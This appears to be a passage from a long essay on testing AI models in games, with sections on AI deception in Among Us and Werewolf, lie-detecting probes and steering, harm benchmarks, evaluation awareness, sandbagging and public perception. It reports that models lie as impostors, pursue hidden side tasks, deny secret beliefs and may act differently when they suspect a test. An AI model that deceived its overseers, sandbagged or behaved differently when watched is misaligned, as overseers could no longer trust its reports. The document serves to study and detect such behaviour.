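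Some of these explanations would be easy to test separately. Andrzejewski's code is public, so someone could give the diamond task to a current model, once with the ten-action memory and once with notes like the dragon team's. If the model filled the box both times, better models would probably explain why drift has become rarer. If it succeeded only with the notes, memory would be the better explanation. Similarly, ordering 50 agents to kill the dragon would show whether the colony's trouble came from its vague goal or its size.

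The comparison is least useful for judging whether agents respect limits. The diamond agent could change 32,768 blocks at a time, and it had little more than a few lines of written instructions to limit it. The dragon team had no cheat commands, and its programs could not write files or start other processes. Its good record therefore doesn't show what Gemini 4 Argon would do with the diamond agent's powers.

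## Lying in games, and what it shows about a model that knows it is playing

The Minecraft agents that made false reports were instructed to be honest. In *hidden-role games* such as Among Us and Werewolf, by contrast, some players can hardly win without misleading the others. Each player gets a secret role, and a small group works against the rest, who try to identify its members.

These games suit research on deception, which is hard to study in ordinary conversation. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of *Among Us*. In their slides about the project, they say that it is surprisingly hard to get models to deceive, and that most other tests either give the model the lie or pressure it into lying. A researcher also has to know what the model believes, because a chatbot that gives a wrong date may be lying or may just be wrong. But if a player in *Among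 Us* kills someone in one room and then claims to have been in another, the log shows that the claim is false, and the player's input shows that it had the correct information.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that the most convincing evidence of an intent to deceive is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. This evidence is rarely available from a model that only chats, because it takes no other actions. In hidden-role games, models both talk and act. *Lies We Can See* (2026) rebuilds Among Us in 3D in Minecraft, so that researchers can also study how agents mislead each other without words.

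### Among Us as a text game

Among Us takes place on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates with small jobs to do, and a few are impostors who try to kill the crewmates without getting caught. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version has five crewmates and two impostors, all played by language models, on a map of 14 rooms.

In the task phase, players take turns. Anyone can move, speak, check the security cameras, report a body or call a meeting. Crewmates can also complete tasks, while impostors can kill, fake a task or travel through vents. A meeting has three rounds of discussion and a vote on whom to eject.

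The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or eject both impostors. The impostors win if the game reaches 50 steps or if they kill enough crewmates, but the paper is inconsistent about how many that is. According to the main text, impostors must outnumber crewmates, but according to the impostors' prompt, equal numbers are enough. If the software follows the main text, the prompt gives the impostors the wrong rule.

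On each turn, a model receives its observations and a list of legal actions. It writes a summary of what has happened and a plan, then picks an action. In one published example, an impostor takes a vent to the Security room and plans to use a supposed wiring task there as an alibi. Researchers can compare a plan like this with what the impostor later tells the others.

The project's *Among Us* post calls the deception natural because the prompt explains the rules and objectives without demanding lies. The distinction is fair, but the prompt still hints strongly at lying. It tells impostors to craft their speech carefully because everyone will vote, and it lists "fake task" as an available action. The training data probably also included text about *Among Us*, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, from which the models would have learned that impostors lie.

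### Rating the deceivers and the detectors

Each model has two ratings, a *Deception Elo* for its games as an impostor and a *Detection Elo* for its games as a crewmate. Both start at 1500 and use the Elo update from the section on scoring, with *K* set to 32. An impostor's expected result is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>)

*R*<sub>i</sub> is the impostor's rating and *R*<sub>c</sub> is the average rating of the crewmates. An impostor rated 1700 against crewmates who average 1500 should win about 76% of the time. It gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

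Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models in April 2025, at a cost of about $2,000. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo ratings than the others. Small models without extended reasoning were about as good at detecting deception as the best models. Newer models were better at deception, but detection showed no such trend. The researchers concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

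That would be worrying if it held in general, since many safety plans rely on AI systems to catch other AI systems. But the ratings are based on wins and losses, and a model can win without using the skill its rating is named after. Crewmates can finish their tasks without identifying an impostor, and an impostor can win by killing efficiently or letting time run out.

Team size may also explain part of the gap. If the software picks a model at random for each seat, an impostor is one of two players on its side and a crewmate is one of five. A skilled crewmate therefore has less influence on the result than a skilled impostor, so the detection ratings would be closer together even if the models' skill at detection varied as much as their skill at deception.

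Other studies disagree about how much lying helps. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in 1,100 games of Among Us, impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of outright lies, and that deception rarely improved their win rate. *Lies We Can See*, however, cites earlier work on a similar game, Hoodwinked, in which stronger models were better deceivers mainly because they argued more persuasively. A direct measure would label every statement as true or false and record whether anyone believed it. *WOLF* (2025) criticises earlier hidden-role tests for not doing this.

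Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used GPT-4o-mini to score each turn from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception in a smaller set of 400 games between two open models, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4. They define a lie as an intentional false statement, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead, including a true statement. An impostor who changes the subject to something true is deceiving without lying. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, in some cases to gain trust.

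The labels don't quite match the definition of lying, though. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini describes lying as "purely about factual correctness", which would include honest mistakes. Models do make such mistakes. In the vent example, the impostor writes in its notes that it is in Medbay when it is already in Electrical.

### Reading lies from a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether the model is being deceptive. It doesn't rely on the model admitting to deception, and it takes very little compute.

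Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took activations from halfway through Phi-4's 40 layers. They trained most of their probes on material unrelated to Among Us, such as a dataset of factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on the game.

The paper's main measure was *AUROC*, the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on an existing set of contrasting prompts scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The paper also reports scores above 0.95 when a probe was given only the deceptive statement, without the reasoning before it.

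These are impressive numbers for probes that had never seen the game, but a probe could score very well by detecting the impostor role instead of deception. The system prompt tells each model whether it is an impostor, the deception label is closely tied to that role, and 77% of the actions in the data are not speech at all. The researchers raise this possibility, and they found that the probes also react to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". The 0.94 for lying is probably more informative, since impostors don't lie all the time. A better test would use only impostors and check whether the probe can separate their true statements from their false ones.

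The researchers also tried to make impostors more honest by *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They used features of Llama 3.3 that seemed to represent honesty. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced nonsense such as "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that in a later attempt on the same model, steering both impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to about 95% with one method and 80% with another, without a measurable loss of ability.

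This can be consistent with the finding that deception rarely helps impostors win. An impostor who admits to a murder will lose, but one who already avoids admitting it may gain little from more elaborate deception.

### Werewolf on a public leaderboard

Werewolf is an older party game with a similar structure. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early version for language models, has eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the werewolves secretly choose a victim, the Seer can learn one player's role, and the Doctor can protect someone. During the day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel.

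In February 2026, Werewolf joined Game Arena, Kaggle's public league. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of communication and negotiation and as a secure place for safety research. A model has to play both sides, so researchers can test whether it detects manipulation and how well it manipulates others, without the stakes of real use. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places at launch. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says these models noticed when a player's votes didn't match its public claims and used this to win over their teammates.

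GPT-5.4 had already taken over first place by April 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, with a rating of 0.00078 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's −0.003776. The newsletter gives no margin of error, so the difference may not be meaningful. The Decoder reports that in a separate Werewolf test by the French startup Foaster.ai, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games and was notably good at deceiving villagers over several rounds.

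The Kaggle leaderboard lists one rating per model, which is a problem for safety purposes because the two roles require skills with opposite implications. A highly ranked model could be excellent at exposing liars or excellent at lying. Separate ratings for werewolves and villagers, like the pair in the Among Us study, would be far more useful to someone choosing a model to monitor other agents.

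### Counting the harm done along the way

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure text games to record lying and other misconduct by agents trying to win. The agent earns reward for in-game achievements, while the benchmark uses labels on the scenes to track deception, killing, the pursuit of power and other harms. A language model wrote the labels because there were more than half a million scenes.

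Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only to collect reward tended to do more harm, and that making agents behave more ethically usually lowered their reward somewhat. But some agents did better on one without doing worse on the other. The models are now very old, so the benchmark is mainly of interest for its method, which scores agents on their conduct as well as their success.

Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a later benchmark with the same idea. Models play 25 Infocom text adventures, including Zork I, by typing commands instead of choosing from a menu. Each game can take a person more than 30 hours. Each model plays every game once with the official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps per run. One score measures progress through labelled checkpoints. The other, called Harm, is based on specific actions considered harmful to some degree, averaged over all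 the games.

A harm score has to be read together with progress, because a model that spends 500 steps lost in a maze has few opportunities to hurt anyone. Suppose one agent commits two harmful acts while completing a fifth of a game, and another commits five while completing all of it. The first has the lower total but does harm at twice the rate relative to its progress.

It also matters whether the game gives the agent a choice. In Zork I, players normally kill a troll to get past it, so an agent that does the same has given only weak evidence of its tendencies. Harm that the agent could easily have avoided is much better evidence, and a benchmark should ideally count it separately.

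### Whether a lie inside the rules counts

An obvious objection is that people don't call a poker player dishonest for bluffing. A model that lies when playing an impostor is doing what the role requires, and it may still be honest with a customer.

Smith and colleagues make a version of this objection about tests of deception generally. In one of their examples, from the honesty dataset MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, like someone writing a story. An actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone either. Gemini almost always dropped the character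 when a message told it to stop role-playing.

Among Us is a somewhat harder case. The impostor needs the other players, which are models that don't know its role, to believe something false. Smith and colleagues distinguish reflexive deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what the other party will think, such as a poker bluff. They list the Among Us study among the most sophisticated cases of deception they know of in current models. So an impostor may really be deceiving its fellow players without deceiving any of the people who built it or use it, and safety researchers worry mostly about models deceiving those people.

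A model that repeatedly talks its way out of ejection has shown that it can invent a cover story, keep it consistent and adapt it to what others know. The capability is real even though the rules invite lying. But the game doesn't show the model's propensity to lie, meaning whether it would do so where nobody had invited it to.

Even the evidence of capability is limited, because the players in the study deceived other language models, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso leave trials with humans for later. A model might also play badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*, so a poor result is weaker evidence than a good one.

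Games provide weaker evidence of a model's propensity to lie, even when it plays honestly. Crewmates almost never lied, but they had little reason to. A more informative test would give an agent a reason to lie when the rules don't permit it. For instance, after a game, the researchers could ask an impostor for an accurate report of what it did, and reward it for a clean record. A false report would then be a lie to the experimenters, which the impostor role wouldn't excuse.

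### Whether detectors trained on game lies work elsewhere

Lie detectors need labelled examples, and lies told in games come with labels, so they can be useful even if they reveal nothing about the liar's character. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say that probes trained on their game data also detect deception in other settings. Those settings were mostly simple datasets of questions or prompts, so a harder test was needed.

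For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games run with the Among Us software, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. They then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary computer task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. In one set of these tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Results kept improving as they added training data.

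This is good evidence that a detector trained on artificial lies can work in a very different setting. It is weaker evidence about game lies in particular, because no source contributed more than 8,000 transcripts, about 5% of the total, and the non-game data included factual questions, pressure to lie and misreported tool results. Retraining the probes without the games would show how much the games add.

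The agents in these tests also misbehaved because a prompt told them to, much like an impostor. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examines lies that come from training instead. One of the models it studies believes that the user is a woman. The model uses feminine forms for the speaker when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Detectors that use a model's activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies. Guessing would give 0.50.

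Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven models from that project and one of their own. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret belief about gender, and 63% for one trained to do badly at maths. This looks like progress, although the two papers use different measures. But a much simpler method did about as well, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. Researchers ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare how likely it is to say yes or no.

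Role-play is a problem for detectors as well as for interpretation. One of these models secretly promotes a fictional company, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If they are right, a probe that works on a model playing an impostor might miss the same model in another role.

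False alarms are another obstacle to using such probes. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest steps. The four agents that beat Minecraft made about 24,000 calls to their model. If each call were one honest step, someone would have to check about 240 false alarms.

### When the model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. Smith and colleagues looked for it by showing models prompts from MASK and asking whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly judged the prompts implausible, and much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job a prompt's writer most likely had, it often answered AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues point out that the question about real use is leading, and a model may not think about realism unless someone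 brings it up.

Games are obviously artificial. The Among Us prompt begins by telling the model that it is "Player 4: white" on a spaceship, and every turn shows the game time out of 50, so any model that has read about Among Us will recognise it. But a model can know it is playing a game without suspecting a safety test, because people also play games for fun. A model that believes it is only playing a game may lie and kill more readily, while one that believes its behaviour is being checked has a reason to behave well. A test in a game could therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

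Even if a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test, this doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Researchers would normally check this by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't. But a model might suspect a test almost every time. If it did so in 95% of 200 runs, only ten would be left for comparison, and those ten might be unusual in other ways.

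A better approach is to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This is difficult with a famous game, because removing everything that identifies it would leave a different game.

A clean record in a game is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks. The Minecraft team's conduct shows that its model can follow rules for 27 hours, which is worth knowing, but a model that suspected a test might have behaved the same way whatever it would do unobserved. Bad behaviour in a game can also be weak evidence, since an impostor's lie to a crewmate reveals very little about its honesty with users. "It was only a game" is a much poorer excuse when an agent breaks the game's rules or gives its operators a false report. If that agent also suspected a test, the suspicion was not enough to stop it.

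## What the public sees and learns from watching AI play

When an AI lies in Among Us, the game's log contains evidence of the lie, but hardly anyone outside the research team will read that log. Many more people will watch an AI play Pokémon, which is the other reason to test AI in famous games.

### The case for a game everyone knows

Andrzejewski argues that awareness is a huge part of AI safety and that the usual evidence does a poor job of raising it. Chat logs are "long and opaque", and ordinary benchmarks have flaws that make people doubt the results. But nearly everyone knows Minecraft, whatever their technical ability.

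Someone who has played a game knows its goal, can judge a move and can often spot a mistake as it happens. Anyone who saw gold and glass appear in Andrzejewski's box of diamonds would realise that something had gone wrong, even if they had never heard of goal drift. But lay readers struggle to see why scoring five points more on a benchmark makes one model much better than another, as the German technology site t3n points out in *Minecraft-Blöcke statt stumpfe Zahlen*.

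Knowing the game can also mislead a viewer, because an agent may make a move for reasons that no human player would have. Engadget reports that Claude, stuck in the Mt. Moon cave, once deliberately let all its creatures faint so that the game would send it back to a Pokémon Center outside. This was a fairly inventive plan, though it looks like a defeat to most players. Claude then made the mistake of deleting its notes on the cave, which a viewer who saw only the screen could easily have missed.

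### Who has been watching

By early 2026, the Claude, GPT and Gemini streams had together attracted hundreds of thousands of comments, according to Mint. Anthropic often brings a "Claude Plays Pokémon" booth to industry conferences, and fans have drawn pictures of Claude's adventures. OpenAI employees kept a GPT stream running on an office television for a while, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised a Gemini win on stage at the company's 2025 developer conference.

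These figures show enthusiasm, but they don't show how many people watched or who they were. One fan can post hundreds of comments, and most viewers probably post none. Pokémon itself is also part of the attraction. In 2014, 1.16 million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which viewers, not an AI, controlled the game by typing button presses. People who visit a booth at an industry conference probably already know something about AI.

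Adi Singh, a high-school student, created MC-Bench so that people could compare AI models by looking at what they build in Minecraft. Two randomly chosen models get the same request, such as a pineapple or the fall of the Berlin Wall. A visitor picks the build they like better or calls it a tie, and only then learns which models made them. The site uses the votes in a public ranking.

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first, winning 85% of 736 votes, and GPT-4.5 ranked second, winning about 73% of more than 1,300. With this many votes, chance would normally move either figure by less than three percentage points, so visitors preferred Claude's builds, assuming the two models faced similar opponents. Hiding the models' names also helps because it keeps people's opinions of Anthropic or OpenAI from affecting their votes. The Pokémon streams, by contrast, put the model's name in the title.

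But the votes on MC-Bench measure which build people like, and a big, colourful pineapple might beat a more accurate one. Visitors also judge only the finished object, so they can't tell whether a model would have respected a boundary or reported a failure honestly. This makes MC-Bench much better at showing progress in ability than at explaining safety.

The CoastRunners clip of the burning boat is better for that purpose, because it is short and one sentence can explain what went wrong. But whoever picks a clip like this strongly influences what the audience concludes.

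### Which moments to show

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested how much the choice of clips matters. Their program watches an agent play Ms. Pac-Man and saves the moments when its choice of move matters most. It uses the agent's own estimates, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

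*I*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The gap is large next to a ghost, where one direction may be fatal, and small in an empty corridor, where going left or right makes little difference.

The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online then watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The clips showed important moments, random moments or the start of play. Amir and Amir compare the last kind to watching an agent until you run out of time.

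Viewers' odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with clips of important moments as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were most misleading when viewers compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent took more risks early on, and viewers thought this would get it killed.

People's confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy. When comparing the middle agent with the best one, they chose more accurately after watching the important moments than after watching random ones, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short clip don't realise what it leaves out.

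In a second experiment with 48 people, a version of the program that avoided near-identical clips made it easier to tell the two weaker agents apart. Many participants said they had seen the weaker one get eaten, which a reel of successes would not have shown.

Someone who watches a Pokémon stream for twenty minutes is in much the same position as the people who saw the opening or random clips. A presenter could do better by choosing moments where the decision mattered, including some where the agent chose wrongly. The original method doesn't transfer directly because a language model doesn't normally produce a *Q* value for every button. Even for Pac-Man, Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may not recognise which situations are important. For a language model, a person would have to choose the clips, and the funniest ones aren't always the most informative.

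### When more explanation does not help

A good clip helps people judge how well an agent plays, but it may not show them why the agent plays that way. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack something in one of the four quarters of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies got hurt.

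Participants first predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did. One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw *reward bars*, and a fourth saw both. The bars are possible because this agent makes a separate estimate for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one, and adds them up:

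*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) + *Q*<sub>2</sub>(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*<sub>6</sub>(*s*, *a*)

If the agent leaves a weak enemy alone, the bars may show that it expected more points from attacking something else.

When participants described at the end how the agent made decisions, those who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than those who had seen neither. The bars seemed to help more than the maps. They also helped people find a flaw in the agent, which greatly overestimated how much harm it would do to its own side. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

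However, no group got better at predicting the agent's next move over the 14 decisions. When the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the people with none made the best. One person without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

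This is the more worrying half of the result for safety, because anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised has to predict what it will do. Regular viewers of a stream may learn more, since they see thousands of decisions rather than fourteen. But 97 of the 124 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, so a general audience would probably have found the task harder.

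*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward bars with moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Participants had to work out what different agents prioritized, such as ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts in Pac-Man, or speed in a driving game. After screening out careless answers, the researchers had 159 participants in the Pac-Man study and 127 in the driving study.

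The bars helped in both games, while the selected moments helped only in Pac-Man. Overall, pairing the bars with selected moments was no better than pairing them with typical ones, though it seemed to help when an agent valued two things almost equally. One Pac-Man agent, for example, valued ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. About 12% of people recognised this from typical moments, and about 30% from selected ones.

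People who saw the bars were more accurate than people who saw only videos, but they weren't more confident or satisfied. A presenter who asks the audience whether an explanation helped may therefore learn very little about whether it did. The same problem affects a user study in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), which used Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. By their own ratings, 36% of users understood more after seeing explanations of which players shared interests and how a move would affect them, compared with 23% for examples alone. Those ratings may partly reflect how convincing the explanations sounded.

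The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Seventy people watched an agent try to make coffee in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, following made-up recipes with ingredients such as lava. The researchers had changed something in each scene, and the agent failed every time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. About half also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the agent would have needed to see to make the right move. Participants then chose the cause of the failure from 16 possible combinations.

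| What the researchers changed | Correct without the extra pictures | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an object it needed | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object it needed | 42% | 84% |
| All four scenes | 27% | 65% |

Even in a simple game with only one fault to find, people who only watched the agent usually couldn't say what had gone wrong. The extra pictures helped a lot and didn't make the task take longer.

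The explanations also made people trust the agent more, although it had just failed four times and the researchers had deliberately trained it to cope badly with change. The added trust could be reasonable if people now knew how to prevent the failure. But a clear explanation of a failure can also make an unreliable agent seem more dependable than it is.

### Whether watching changes views on AI safety

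None of these experiments asked whether people thought differently about AI safety afterwards. *Us vs. Them* (2017) comes closer. It describes interviews with 22 people about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human, and feared it might return as a threat to their existence.

This suggests that a famous game can provoke strong feelings about AI, but interviews without a comparison group can't show how much the match changed people's views. People can also fear an AI without understanding it. AlphaGo could only play Go, so people who saw AlphaGo itself as a threat had misunderstood it, even if they were right to worry about later systems.

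The claim that watching games helps people understand AI safety therefore rests mostly on argument and audience numbers. Researchers could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning people to watch ten minutes of the diamond agent, read its log or read a short summary. They could then ask everyone what might go wrong if a company let a similar agent work alone for a day, and ask again a month later. If the viewers answered no better than the people who read the summary, watching the game would have added little to their understanding.

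### Failing at a children's game

When Claude spent days lost in a video game cave that children got through in the 1990s, viewers might naturally conclude that it couldn't be good at anything difficult. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this *human projection*, the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

One study used 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT, using the now very old GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It was no more likely to succeed on problems that people find easy than on those they find hard, but participants expected it to be. When they saw it fail an easy problem, they lowered their expectations more than when it failed a hard one.

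An experiment with a parenting chatbot had similar results. Some parents saw useless answers that a person might plausibly have given, and others saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one (the first kind of answer) or recommend baby food (the second). Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

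People also tend to assume that an AI that does well or badly at one task will do the same at others. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they expect this even after seeing evidence against it. The mistake can lead to too much trust as well as too little. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's successes and failures. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because people expect them to succeed at tasks where they fail.

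However, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people's reliance on an AI tool depended little on whether they had seen it fail at easy or hard tasks. They showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. They bid less after seeing more mistakes, as expected. The average bid was $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

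The results may be compatible. These participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then bid on more diagrams, so they could see clearly where the tool failed. A Pokémon viewer has to guess what a failure in a cave means for office work. Anthis and colleagues also asked how useful people expected AI to be in general, and mistakes on easy diagrams did lower those expectations significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. A public stream is most likely to affect general opinions of this kind.

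The obvious correction is to show the same model's results on real work next to its results in the game. While Claude Opus 4.5 was struggling with an office building in Pokémon, a programmer who had been reading about the run said the same model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day, with some human feedback. That's only one person's impression, and the success rate on a set of real programming tasks would be much better evidence.

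Showing the blurry screenshot and the notes the model had to work with would also help viewers see why the task was hard for it. Every clip also needs a date. Someone watching an early 2025 clip of Claude lost in Viridian Forest should know that newer Claude models have finished both Pokémon Red and FireRed.

### Winning it

After AlphaGo won the first game of its match against Lee Sedol, which it went on to win 4–1, Irpan (2016) saw comments from people who regretted missing the chance to bet on a 5–0 result. Irpan called the win historic but objected that one game was not enough to infer a clean sweep, let alone human-level general AI within a few years.

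A simple calculation supports Irpan. Suppose someone had no idea how strong AlphaGo was and treated every possible chance of it winning a game as equally likely. After seeing it win once, they should have put its chance of winning all of the next four games at only one in three.

The number of attempts is therefore one of the most useful things a presenter can put on the screen. Viewers of the Ender Dragon win, for example, should know that it comes from a single run. Viewers of a run that lasted months should also know whether anyone restarted it or changed the software during it.

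The harness is harder to explain, and it often matters more. A caption could list what the model saw, which tools it had and whether people gave it hints. If Boyd's Jev run had had a caption mentioning Claude Opus 5 and the 474 changes, few viewers would have credited the win to Jev alone.

The best demonstration would show two runs side by side, with either the same model on two harnesses or two models on the same harness. Viewers could then see how much the harness contributes, and they would be less likely to dismiss every win as its work. Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from images alone, and an audience that has learned to distrust harnesses should be more impressed by that result.

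### The text beside the screen

Many streams show the model's reasoning next to the game. In one message quoted by Mint, Claude wrote "Wait! I see it now!" and gave the coordinates of an opening in a wall. The model writes this text before acting, and it may not contain the real cause of the next move, though viewers will naturally assume it does. The reward bars in the experiments above, by contrast, show numbers that the agent used to choose its action.

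Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can tell which sentences in an AI model's written reasoning led to later ones. They had two models solve simple maths problems in writing. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

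In one example, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model still wrote this when the researchers removed an earlier sentence that repeats the details of the problem, although most readers would probably guess that it came from that sentence. It wrote something else only when they removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

The study shows that people can't reliably tell from reading the text which parts the model needed. It doesn't show that the reasoning is a sham, because the problem also gave the length of the sprints. The model could have used the repeated details when they were there and read the length from the problem once they were gone.

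Games make it easy to show an audience whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions. A presenter can load a saved position, remove a sentence from the model's reasoning and see whether it still presses the same button. Because a model's choices can vary even when its reasoning is left unchanged, the presenter should repeat the test several times with and without the sentence. If Claude still walks to the opening in the wall without having written "I see it now", that line probably didn't cause the move.

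People are also more likely to read feelings into text written in the first person. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could appear to "panic" in Pokémon when its creatures were close to fainting, and that its play got worse. The word is useful shorthand for behavior viewers could see, but it also suggests an inner experience that neither the text nor the play can confirm. A presenter could instead show how often the model makes certain mistakes when its creatures are healthy and when they are weak. That would tell viewers when to expect more mistakes and leave open whether the model feels anything.

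How a stream presents its model may matter as much as what the model writes. Dreyfuss and Raux had people make 60 choices between an AI and a human to solve maths problems. The AI was better than the human only at the hard problems. One group saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw it as a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% of the second. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which 55% of the first group and 73% of the second did.

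The Pokémon streams have most of those human touches, including a named player that describes its plans in the first person. Removing them might give viewers a more accurate idea of what the model can do, but would probably drive many viewers away. A reasonable compromise is to keep the character on the stream and use the plainer style in the captions and summaries, which people read to find out what happened.

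## What a model already knows about a famous game

Fans have published thousands of walkthroughs, maps and wiki pages about popular games, and language models train on much of this material. If a model goes straight to the right shop, it may have worked out where to go, or it may have learned the location in training. A model's *prior knowledge*, meaning what it learned about a game before playing, makes a win harder to interpret.

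### The parcel in the notes

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots. It did not publish the harness, the cost, or the number of steps or attempts with the announcement.

Qingze Hu, the independent developer behind the Pokémon Sapphire run in the first section, tried to replicate the result a month later. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes a harness of about 800 lines. Each turn, the model receives one screenshot and its own notes, and can press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed.

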